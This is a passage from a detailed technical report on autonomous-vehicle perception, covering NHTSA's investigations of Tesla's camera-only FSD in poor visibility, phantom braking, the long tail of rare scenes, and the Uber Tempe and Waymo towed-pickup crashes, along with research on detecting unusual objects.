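The warning also has to come early. If a car is travelling at 65 mph toward a stopped car and the driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking, the car covers 87 metres in that time. It covers another 84 while braking at 5 metres per second squared. The warning must come about 170 metres before the stopped car, which is about six seconds away at 65 mph. A warning one second before impact would be too late for the driver to start braking.

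A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 1 of every 1,000 minutes of driving. With a low threshold, the software might detect 95% of those minutes and give a false warning in 1% of the others. The driver then gets about ten false warnings for each correct one and may learn to ignore them all. A higher threshold might cut false warnings to 0.1% of minutes, or about one every 17 hours of driving, but detect only 60% of the dangerous minutes.

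In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less intrusive by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. This makes false alerts less annoying, but a driver who is looking away is more likely to miss a correct one. NHTSA has asked for the studies behind this change.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

In November 2023, a Tesla running FSD hit and killed a pedestrian. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. The crash was one of four that led NHTSA to open investigation PE24031 in October 2024, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

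On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, including the one that killed the pedestrian and another that caused an injury. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

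This looks like a common-cause failure. The poor image that hid the vehicle also caused the software meant to detect poor images to fail, so the driver lost both protections at once.

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed. Preventing them would still have depended on how the drivers responded to an earlier warning. NHTSA is concerned that the system fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly "both as originally deployed and later updated".

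There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office noted in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Federal investigators are separately examining Tesla's delays in reporting crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

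Radar would probably have helped in some of these crashes, especially where the vehicle ahead was moving, since conventional radar often can't pick out a stopped one. The old radar would probably have helped least in the crash that killed the pedestrian, because Tesla already considered it poor at detecting people in 2016. A modern imaging radar might have done better.

### The document titled "Radar Saves Us"

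On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. The fourth concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. It asked for the emails, meeting notes, technical reports and test records connected with the document.

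The document's contents aren't public. Electrek thinks it almost certainly contains a Tesla analysis showing that radar detects things cameras miss. That is possible, but the title could also fit one engineer's proposal or a collection of incidents from before 2021. The supporting test records would be much stronger evidence than the title, because they could show which radar Tesla tested, in what conditions and against which version of the camera software.

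Tesla originally had until August 12 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers, including the one on this document, to September 23. As of early December, neither a reply to that request nor a decision in the case was public.

The public might not see even a complete reply. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents in the earlier investigation's public file were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA published no version of one 2025 reply because Tesla had requested confidentiality for all of it, according to the agency's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

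### Photon counting and newer software

Tesla's main answer to glare is a technique it calls direct photon counting. Cameras normally convert the sensor's raw readings into an image that looks good to people. A standard image has 256 levels of brightness, compared with 4,096 for a 12-bit sensor, so a faint difference between a car and the bright haze around it can disappear in the conversion. Photon counting apparently gives the network the raw readings instead.

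In April 2025, Tesla described photon counting as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation from glare, according to NHTSA. The technique can preserve differences that the conversion would erase. But it can't restore detail where the light has pushed the sensor to its maximum, because a car and the sky behind it then have the same raw reading. It also can't do much about thick fog or dust, which weaken the contrast before the light reaches the lens. Photon counting is therefore a plausible remedy for some glare, but Tesla hasn't published measurements showing how much.

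Tesla can also point out that FSD has changed a lot since the fatal 2023 crash. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* describes a feature from September 2026 that can steer to avoid an imminent frontal collision. It works only on cars with Tesla's newer computer; older cars get a reduced version of the software without it. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, reports that version 15, from November, also adjusts the car's speed better in bad weather. That improvement helps only if the car recognises that visibility is poor.

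### Braking for nothing

Dropping radar was supposed to end some false alarms, such as braking for bridges, but owners soon began to complain about "phantom braking", in which the car slowed suddenly with nothing ahead. Typically, a car on a highway lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022.

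NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) notes that some of Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests the change replaced some false alarms with others, although recalls and news coverage also affected the number of complaints. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the unexpected braking. Complaints to the agency fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

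The agency closed the inquiry on June 29, 2026. It had found no collisions and considered the demonstrated hazard low, but it stressed that closing the case didn't mean there was no defect. The decline in complaints supports Tesla's view that better software can solve a perception problem without another sensor. The evidence would be stronger if Tesla had also published how often its system missed real hazards, because engineers can reduce false braking by raising the threshold for braking, which can also cause more misses. NHTSA has asked Tesla for figures on both false braking and misses for every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility.

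The closed inquiry also doesn't cover every case of a Tesla stopping unexpectedly. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary, so it isn't clear whether perception played a part.

### Grey kittens at night

Tesla's robotaxis drove without supervision in Austin only by day until May 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi service in Austin achieves monumental new accomplishment*. In October, Tesla moved the service's closing time from 10 to 11 p.m. When asked why it couldn't run later, Musk replied that the main problem was avoiding pets at night, "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark," as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more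 crashes*.

A kitten 15 centimetres tall and 25 metres away would be 12 pixels tall in the camera from the earlier examples. That may be enough for a network to recognise it by day, but in the dark the kitten and the road may be almost equally bright. Conventional radar wouldn't help much, because a kitten returns only a weak echo. A lidar with the AT128's spacing would place about ten points on it, regardless of street lighting. If Musk's explanation is complete, Tesla is limiting its service because of a problem that lidar could make much easier to solve. But his remark includes no error rates, and the company may have other reasons for the limited hours.

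### Measuring the effect of removing radar

The nine crashes show that the camera-only system and its warnings can fail together in poor visibility. They don't show how often this happens, because Tesla hasn't published how many miles FSD drives in fog, glare and dust. Nine crashes would be a serious problem over 10 million such miles but a very good record over a billion.

A human was also supposed to be watching the road. Nine crashes would correspond to 900 software failures if drivers prevented 99 of every 100 crashes the software would otherwise have caused, but to only 18 if they prevented half. Comparing crash counts would therefore partly measure how attentive the drivers were, and it wouldn't show how the same cars would do without a driver.

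Tesla's camera-only cars have no matched fleet with radar for comparison. The best substitute may be Tesla's records from 2021 and 2022, when otherwise similar cars with and without radar were on the road at the same time. Tesla could compare crashes, sudden driver interventions and false braking per mile in the same weather. This wouldn't fully isolate the effect of radar, because the two groups ran different software. The monthly mileage that NHTSA requested won't help, since it starts in July 2024 and isn't divided by visibility. NHTSA also requested any tests in poor visibility from before or after the change, and comparisons between sensor configurations, which would be more useful.

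The cleanest experiment would use test cars with cameras and imaging radar, and would track every other vehicle's position independently, for example by fitting those vehicles with precise satellite positioning. Engineers would record thousands of encounters in fog, glare and dust. They would run two equally well-trained versions of the software on the same recordings, one with radar data and one without. For each version, they would count missed vehicles and false braking events, and measure how early it detected each vehicle and warned the driver.

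Suppose the camera-only version misses 1 vehicle in 1,000 and the radar version misses 1 in 2,000. If engineers tested each version on separate recordings, they would need about 47,000 encounters per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they tested both on the same recordings, about 16,000 encounters would be enough, provided the radar version never misses a vehicle that the camera-only version detects. They could then add the radar data only to the degradation detection. If that alone produced warnings several seconds earlier, radar could make a supervised car safer even without influencing the steering or brakes.

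## Rare objects and familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements

The Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust began with poor visibility. A perception system can also fail in clear weather with every sensor working, because the scene differs too much from the recordings it was trained on. The scene may be a novel configuration, meaning familiar things in an arrangement, position or role that was rare or absent in the training data. Pickups are common, for example, but few recordings show one being towed backwards at an angle.

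### Why training leaves gaps

Rare things have little influence on a network during training. Suppose a training set contains a million vehicles, 50 of which lie on their side. A network that gets all 50 wrong and everything else right is correct on 99.995% of the vehicles. Training reduces the average loss, and slightly better bounding boxes on the other 999,950 vehicles usually reduce it more than recognising those 50 would.

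The network may also learn a rule that works on the training data but isn't the one its developers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls this shortcut learning and traces many failures to it. If every school bus in the recordings stands upright on asphalt, the rule "long yellow thing on asphalt with wheels at the bottom" fits the labels as well as "school bus" does. Developers usually test on held-back recordings from the same cities and cameras, where the shortcut also works, so the test doesn't expose it.

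The error appears under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. In *Be Persistent*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) see traces of shortcut learning both in this problem and in networks' vulnerability to deliberately manipulated images.

Collecting an example of every possible scene isn't feasible, because the number of combinations grows faster than the amount of data. With 100 types of object, 20 orientations, 20 positions on or near the road and 10 kinds of light and weather, a single object can appear in 400,000 combinations. A second object with its own type, orientation and position raises the number to 16 billion, and ten million labelled images could show at most 0.06% of them. Most of these combinations never occur on a road, and a network doesn't need training examples of each one if what it learns about orientation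 from one object carries over to others. Much of the disagreement about rare events is about how far this kind of learning carries over.

### The long tail in numbers

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of surprise, and a car meets each kind once every 100 million miles on average. The car then meets a surprise of some kind about once every 10,000 miles. If engineers fix 100 kinds, they remove 1% of the surprises, and the average distance between surprises grows to 10,101 miles.

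Developers can do much better by fixing how the system handles each kind after the fleet first meets it. The chance that the fleet hasn't met a particular kind after T miles is e^(−T / 100 million). After 500 million miles this is 0.7%, so about 70 kinds remain unmet, and the fleet meets the next one after 1.5 million more miles on average. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would drive 500 million miles in two and a half years.

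Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer, argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that simply driving, failing and fixing, over and over, may not be enough. If the distribution of surprises has a heavy tail, there are always many more kinds that are rarer still. Suppose a fleet faces 100,000 kinds of surprise that each occur once in a billion miles, and a million kinds that each occur once in 10 billion. Each group produces an average of one surprise every 10,000 miles, but the fleet takes far longer to work through the rarer kinds.

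| Miles driven, with every surprise fixed | Miles between new surprises, 10,000 kinds only | With the rarer kinds added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 3,300 |
| 100 million | 27,000 | 4,400 |
| 500 million | 1.5 million | 6,400 |
| 5 billion | practically unlimited | 16,000 |

With the heavy tail, the first 500 million miles of fixes remove only about half of the surprises.

Nobody knows the real distribution, but some evidence suggests that driving behaviour has a heavy tail. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that a power law describes the random variation in how people and automated vehicles drive, especially at the extremes. Under a power law, an event twice as extreme might be eight times rarer, whereas under a bell curve an event at six standard deviations is more than a million times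 rarer than one at three. However, they studied how far behaviour varies and did not count kinds of surprise.

The heavy-tail argument is much weaker if a fix for one kind of surprise also works for others. A network that learns to brake for deer, cows and horses may also brake for a llama. The 100 fixes in the first example would remove 50% of the surprises instead of 1% if each also worked for 49 related kinds.

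Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises the car, "the unlikely hero". A remote assistant could help with situations that no engineer foresaw, but only if the car recognises in time that it needs help.

### Strange poses, pasted objects and new places

Several experiments from 2018 measured how badly networks of that time handled unfamiliar arrangements. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) took detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a traffic light, and rendered each on a plain background in random positions and rotations. They then tested whether Inception-v3, a Google network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, could name the objects. The network was right 83% of the time from common viewpoints, but 3.09% of the time for the median object in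 random poses.

The smallest rotation that fooled the network, starting from a pose it had recognised, was typically between 8 and 10 degrees. Many of the errors carried over to other networks. Of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently mislabelled, 75.5% also fooled YOLOv3, an object detector with different training data.

The 3% figure overstates the danger on roads. Random poses include buses floating upside down and vehicles so far away that they fill few pixels, and the network did much better on objects close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues' retraining experiment matters more for the long tail. They added odd poses of the 30 objects to the training data of AlexNet, an older network. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but for seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned how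 those particular objects look from odd angles, but little about how fire trucks in general look from below. This is evidence that such fixes don't carry over to other objects of the same class, though it comes from a small network and only 30 training objects.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into others. A strong detector often missed an elephant pasted into a living room, and in one position labelled it a chair. The elephant also affected the detection of objects it didn't touch. The detector no longer found a cup and some books, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

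To measure this, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. The detections of the original objects changed substantially at 20.6% of the positions, and at 4.5% of the positions where the pasted object covered none of the original ones.

In one image that suggests why, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. When the researchers blanked out everything outside the cat's box, the label stayed the same, but when they also blanked out the background inside the box, it changed to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it changed to "dog". The detector was using features of the surroundings to help classify the animal. This can help it recognise a small or half-hidden object in its usual place, but can cause errors when the place is unusual.

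Pasting objects into photographs leaves sharp edges that real photographs don't have, which may explain some of the errors. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a newer version of the test, in which an image generator adds the objects to street scenes. The detector, Grounding DINO, searches for whatever a text prompt describes, here an "object on the street". It consistently missed a robot in some areas of the road and found it in others. Its misses seemed to depend more on an object's location than on what the object was.

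Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, isolated the effect of a new location on animal recognition. They used 57,868 images from 20 automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on images from ten of the cameras, then tested it on new images from those ten and from nine others. Both groups of cameras were in the same region and covered the same species in a similar mix. The network's error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones.

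Cropping each image to the animal reduced the error rate to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, so the background can't fully explain the gap. Differences in lighting and camera angle probably contribute. Researchers still use these images to test distribution shift, for example in *WildIng* (2026). A robotaxi company that expands to a new city faces the same kind of shift, so good results in Phoenix don't guarantee good results in Boston.

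### How people and newer models compare

Networks have since improved a great deal. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred or noisy photographs. In 85,120 trials, people saw an image for 200 milliseconds and picked one of 16 categories. The best networks matched or beat people on most of the sets. Larger training sets, of up to 940 million images, helped more than changes in network design.

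The networks still made different mistakes from people, but even networks with very different designs and training tended to fail on the same images as one another, much like the pairs that Gottschalk and colleagues tested. However, a driver can watch an odd shape for longer than a fifth of a second as the car approaches.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested how much the extra time matters. They rendered 51 everyday objects without a background, both upright and in unusual rotations, and had 24 people and a range of models choose between two names for each image, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

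| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-recognition networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Without a time limit, people took two seconds on average. A driver at 30 mph who first notices an overturned trailer from 100 metres away has that much time. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) points out that people need longer the further an object is turned from upright, while a standard network uses the same processing for every image.

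Nearly half of the rotated images showed poses that another network, EfficientNet, had got wrong, which put the five networks at a disadvantage. But even on the rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised, they averaged only 80%, while people were almost perfect. The mistakes suggest that networks rely on details where people rely on overall structure. For example, the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches.

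Gemini's score shows that machines' difficulty with unusual poses can be overcome. Ollikka and colleagues can't tell whether the model uses the two names to reinterpret the image, as a person can, or was simply trained on more suitable data. In an earlier test, EfficientNet also mislabelled only 14.5% of random poses, compared with roughly 97% for Inception-v3 in 2018, though the two tests used different objects.

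Newer versions of large vision-language models such as Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, which take both images and text as input, still have trouble with spatial relations that a driver reads at a glance. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini on simple visual tasks and found their vision much less robust than human vision. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) used the rotated letter E from eye tests. The models did well when the E faced right, its usual direction, but when they were wrong, they mostly gave the same wrong direction. One likely reason is that matching images to captions during training rewards a model more for identifying what is in a picture than for identifying which way it faces. Such a model might recognise a truck on the road but not which way it is pointing.

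A driver also has to judge whether a pedestrian has noticed the car. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), people and models chose which of several objects a person in a photograph was looking at.

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE (a network for this task) | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
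| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

The general models seem to rely on head direction and largely ignore the eyes. The human figures come from a pilot study of roughly equal difficulty. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2, and the specialised network's lead suggests that suitable training helps.

### Tempe, 2018: a woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and none reported a fault.

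The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right lane. The woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. NTSB investigators reconstructed how the software classified her and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | drives along the lane to the left of the car |
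| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between the two movements above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | rides along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | moves into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from how things with the same label usually move. Whenever the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the woman as stationary until it had a few new ones. When a label lasted long enough, it assumed that she was travelling along the lane like a car or a cyclist. If it had kept her positions for one second, they would have shown her moving more than a metre toward the car's lane, whatever the label.

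The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to where she was crossing, because the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The designers had in effect built in a shortcut by hand, using an object's location to help determine what it could be.

The car was 74 metres from the collision point 3.9 seconds before impact. With half a second of delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, it could have stopped within 50 metres. A better sensor would have made little difference, since radar had already detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

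Uber's software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. The design didn't allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up about one second before the impact.

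Uber's converted Volvo came with Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which was inactive while Uber's software drove. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done somewhat worse. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision.

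A person pushing a bicycle across a road at night is not especially unusual. Yet Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times without the company discovering the fault in how they handled such a pedestrian. Repeated driving in ordinary traffic can reveal little about how a system will handle a particular arrangement.

### Phoenix, 2023: a pickup towed at an angle

Waymo's collisions with a towed pickup, mentioned earlier as an example of a misread relation, involved a different kind of error. Both vehicles were familiar, but the pickup faced backwards and didn't follow in the tow truck's track. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned sharply to one side. In Phoenix, the tow truck drove straight along the middle turn lane while part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where the Waymo was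 approaching from behind.

Waymo hasn't published its prediction method, but a simple calculation shows how such an arrangement can cause a wrong prediction. A car normally moves in the direction it points, forwards or in reverse. Suppose a tow truck pulls a pickup straight along the road at 10 metres per second, with the pickup's body turned 20 degrees from the road. Software that relies on the pickup's orientation would predict that it will be 3.4 metres farther to the side after one second. That is almost a full lane width, so the software may predict that the pickup is about to clear the lane when it will still block part of it.

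After one second, the pickup would not be where the system had predicted, and after several seconds, the same error would have occurred many times in the same direction. A system could treat such repeated errors as a warning and, for example, rely less on the object's orientation and more on its measured movement. In both Tempe and Phoenix, recent positions were a better guide than assumptions about how such an object normally behaves.

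Both collisions were at low relative speed, and according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), neither car was carrying passengers. The company calls the arrangement exceptionally rare, but the second car met it within minutes of the first because the tow truck kept driving. Waymo finished installing its fix on January 12, 2024, about a month after the collisions, and on February 16 it filed the recall, which covered the systems of 444 vehicles. One kind of failure can therefore be fixed quickly, but the recall doesn't show whether the fix also helps with other unfamiliar arrangements, such as a boat sliding sideways on its trailer.

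### Searching for rare events

More driving data helps, as Geirhos and colleagues found for images in general, but most miles contain nothing unusual. A developer can instead search its recordings for rare events and train on those. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this for a public dataset. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, an automatic search using rules and a vision-language model picked out 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the original distance.

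The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with images from eight cameras. The scenes include a flock of birds, a falling scooter, flooded roads and cyclists losing control. Some of the cities appear only in the test set, so the benchmark also measures how well a model performs in unfamiliar cities.

A model has to plan the car's path for the next five seconds. Passing an obstacle on the left can be as good as passing it on the right, so it would be unfair to compare the model's path with the one the car took. Waymo instead had trained raters grade three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10. The raters took off two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

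The model's path gets the same score as a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At 25 mph or more, it must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Beyond these limits, the score drops quickly. For example, a path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3, at three seconds. The final score is the average of the scores at three and five seconds, with a minimum of 4.

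The best published score on the hidden test set was 7.986 in the 2025 results that Xu and colleagues discuss. *DriveMA* (2026) raised it to 8.079 in May 2026, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) raised it to 8.135 in October. The October result used Alpamayo 1.5, a model that had trained on a different vehicle with different cameras, so some driving skill carries over. But because no scene can score below 4, the averages overstate performance. A model that drove perfectly in two thirds of the scenes and took a completely wrong path in the rest would score 8. On especially hard scenes that Waymo selected, the smaller DriveMA model scored 7.251, compared with 8.060 overall.

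In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, training on rare events raised a simple model's score on an internal test only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more camera views raised it by another 0.08. About 2,000 training segments may be too few, and Waymo's fleet can supply far more.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compares models on a similar dataset that none of them was trained on, and concludes that models which reason in words generalise better to rare scenes. The best of these, Alpamayo 1.5, averaged 4.69, against 3.52 for the best conventional model. But another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored 3.13, below both conventional end-to-end models, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. Most averages were between 3 and 5, a range that corresponds to ignoring the route instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

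### Generating rare scenes

Developers can also create scenes that their cars have never recorded. Many now use a world model, a network that learns from driving recordings to predict how a scene will continue, often as realistic video from every camera. An engineer can add an object or change the car's action and generate a new version of the scene. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows generated scenes with tigers and horses on roads.

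*M4World* (2026) tests whether such scenes improve a detector that tended to miss trucks hauling trees. The researchers adapted their world model with a few real clips of these trucks, generated more and added them to the detector's training data. The detector then found more of the trucks and performed no worse on ordinary traffic. The method can fix a known weakness with only a few real clips, but somebody first had to notice that tree-hauling trucks were a problem. According to the paper, developers usually define such cases one at a time. If generated scenes let engineers fix 5,000 of the 10,000 kinds of surprise instead of 100, they would cut surprises by half, but they would still have to find those 5,000 kinds.

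Better detection doesn't always lead to better driving, so some researchers test the whole driving model in closed-loop simulation, where its actions change what happens next. If it brakes late, the simulated obstacle is closer in the next frame. *OpenLongTail* (2026) uses such a simulator to compare models trained with real and generated rare scenes, and counts their collisions around cyclists, unusual vehicles, work zones and complex intersections. This is a stricter test than having a model plan a single five-second path, though the results depend on how realistic the simulator is.

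A world model can also learn to underestimate danger. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that recordings of real driving contain almost no collisions. If the pedestrian jumped back or the driver braked in time in every recorded close call, a world model trained on these recordings may predict that the pedestrian will jump back even if the car doesn't brake. A planner relying on this prediction would brake too little. The researchers built a model meant to predict safe and dangerous outcomes without favouring either, and tested it on a research van with staged pedestrian crossings.

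*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that software which searches for dangerous scenes may generate physically impossible ones, and that better performance on those may not reduce real risk. It also notes that the field has no standard way to measure how much of the long tail of rare situations a set of generated scenes covers, or how much safer the set makes a car.

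Developers could partly measure whether fixes carry over to new kinds of surprise by leaving some kinds out of training. They might train a model on generated scenes of 80 kinds and test it on real recordings of 20 others. If failures on those 20 fell almost as much as on the first 80, the heavy tail would be much less of a problem. If they hardly fell, as with Alcorn's seven unfamiliar objects, engineers would still have to find and fix most kinds one by one.

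## Detecting obstacles that have no name

If fixes for rare objects transfer poorly to new kinds of objects, a car needs safeguards that work even when its detector has no class for an object in the lane. Road debris alone makes this a practical problem. Between 2011 and 2014, it contributed to more than 50,000 crashes, 10,000 injuries and 125 deaths a year, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025).

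### Occupancy maps

The simplest safeguard is to check whether something solid fills the space ahead, without identifying it. An occupancy map divides the space around the car into cells, each of which is free, filled or unknown. The software treats a returning laser pulse as evidence that the cell that reflected it is filled and that the cells it crossed on the way are free. Cells beyond the reflection stay unknown.

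The software can combine many pulses by storing the logarithm of the odds for each cell, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the cell is filled. An unknown cell starts at 0, which corresponds to 50%. The software might add 0.85 for each return and subtract 0.4 for each pulse that passes through. Three returns bring a cell to 2.55, or 93%. The calculation doesn't require an object's class, so it works the same way for a sofa as for a car.

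Thin and hanging objects are harder to detect because most pulses miss them. Suppose a chain hangs across a driveway, and in one cell of a flat grid three pulses hit it while 20 pass above or below. The cell's value is 3 × 0.85 − 20 × 0.4 = −5.45, so the map shows free road with 99.6% confidence. Dividing the grid into height layers reduces this error. If only four of the 20 pulses pass through the 20-centimetre layer that contains the chain, that layer's value is 0.95, which means a 72% probability that it is occupied. Layers also let the car drive under a branch 3 metres up and still stop for a barrier at bumper height.

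A chain may also fall between two rows of laser points. The AT128 lidar's rows are 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so one sweep has only about a 20% chance of hitting a level chain 2 centimetres thick. But if the car is approaching at 15 mph, the lidar makes about 30 more sweeps before the car has to brake, and some of them will almost certainly hit the chain. It is harder to tell those few intermittent points from noise.

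The software has to ignore returns from the road surface, but it can discard low objects along with them. It estimates where the surface is and might remove everything less than 15 centimetres above it, including a plank 10 centimetres high. Lowering the limit doesn't help much at long range, because an error of 0.2 degrees in the estimated slope of the road shifts the estimated surface by 17 centimetres at 50 metres. Nekrasov and colleagues note that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller objects.

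At 100 metres, roughly the stopping distance from 65 mph, a lidar gets about two points per sweep from a tyre lying flat. A car that slowed down for two points would also slow down for a lot of dust and spray.

A camera-only system has to predict the map. A network places image features in a three-dimensional grid, much as it does for a bird's-eye view, and calculates the probability that each cell is filled. Developers can make the training labels by merging lidar sweeps from several seconds of driving. Such a network can mark cells as filled even when it has no name for the object in them, because many solid things have similar outlines and cast shadows where they touch the road. But it learned these cues from recordings, so it can also miss an unfamiliar object. Distance errors can also put an object in the wrong cells. With half-metre cells, the earlier example's 2-metre stereo error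 at 50 metres shifts an object by four cells.

### Matching image regions to words

A filled cell may contain a concrete block or a cloud of exhaust, and the car should treat these differently. An open-vocabulary detector can name many things that nobody labelled for driving. It converts each image region and each phrase, such as "mattress", into lists of numbers of the same length. Training on captioned images moves matching lists closer together. In use, the detector picks the phrase whose list is most similar to the region's.

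Suppose a region scores 28 for "mattress", 25 for "car" and 20 for "road". Raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results gives probabilities of 95%, 5% and 0.03%. Without "mattress" in the list, the same region is classified as a car with 99% probability. Engineers can add words to an open vocabulary without retraining the model, but they still have to supply those words. A general prompt such as "object on the street" avoids the need to name each object, but it isn't reliable either, as Grounding DINO's misses in the earlier robot test show.

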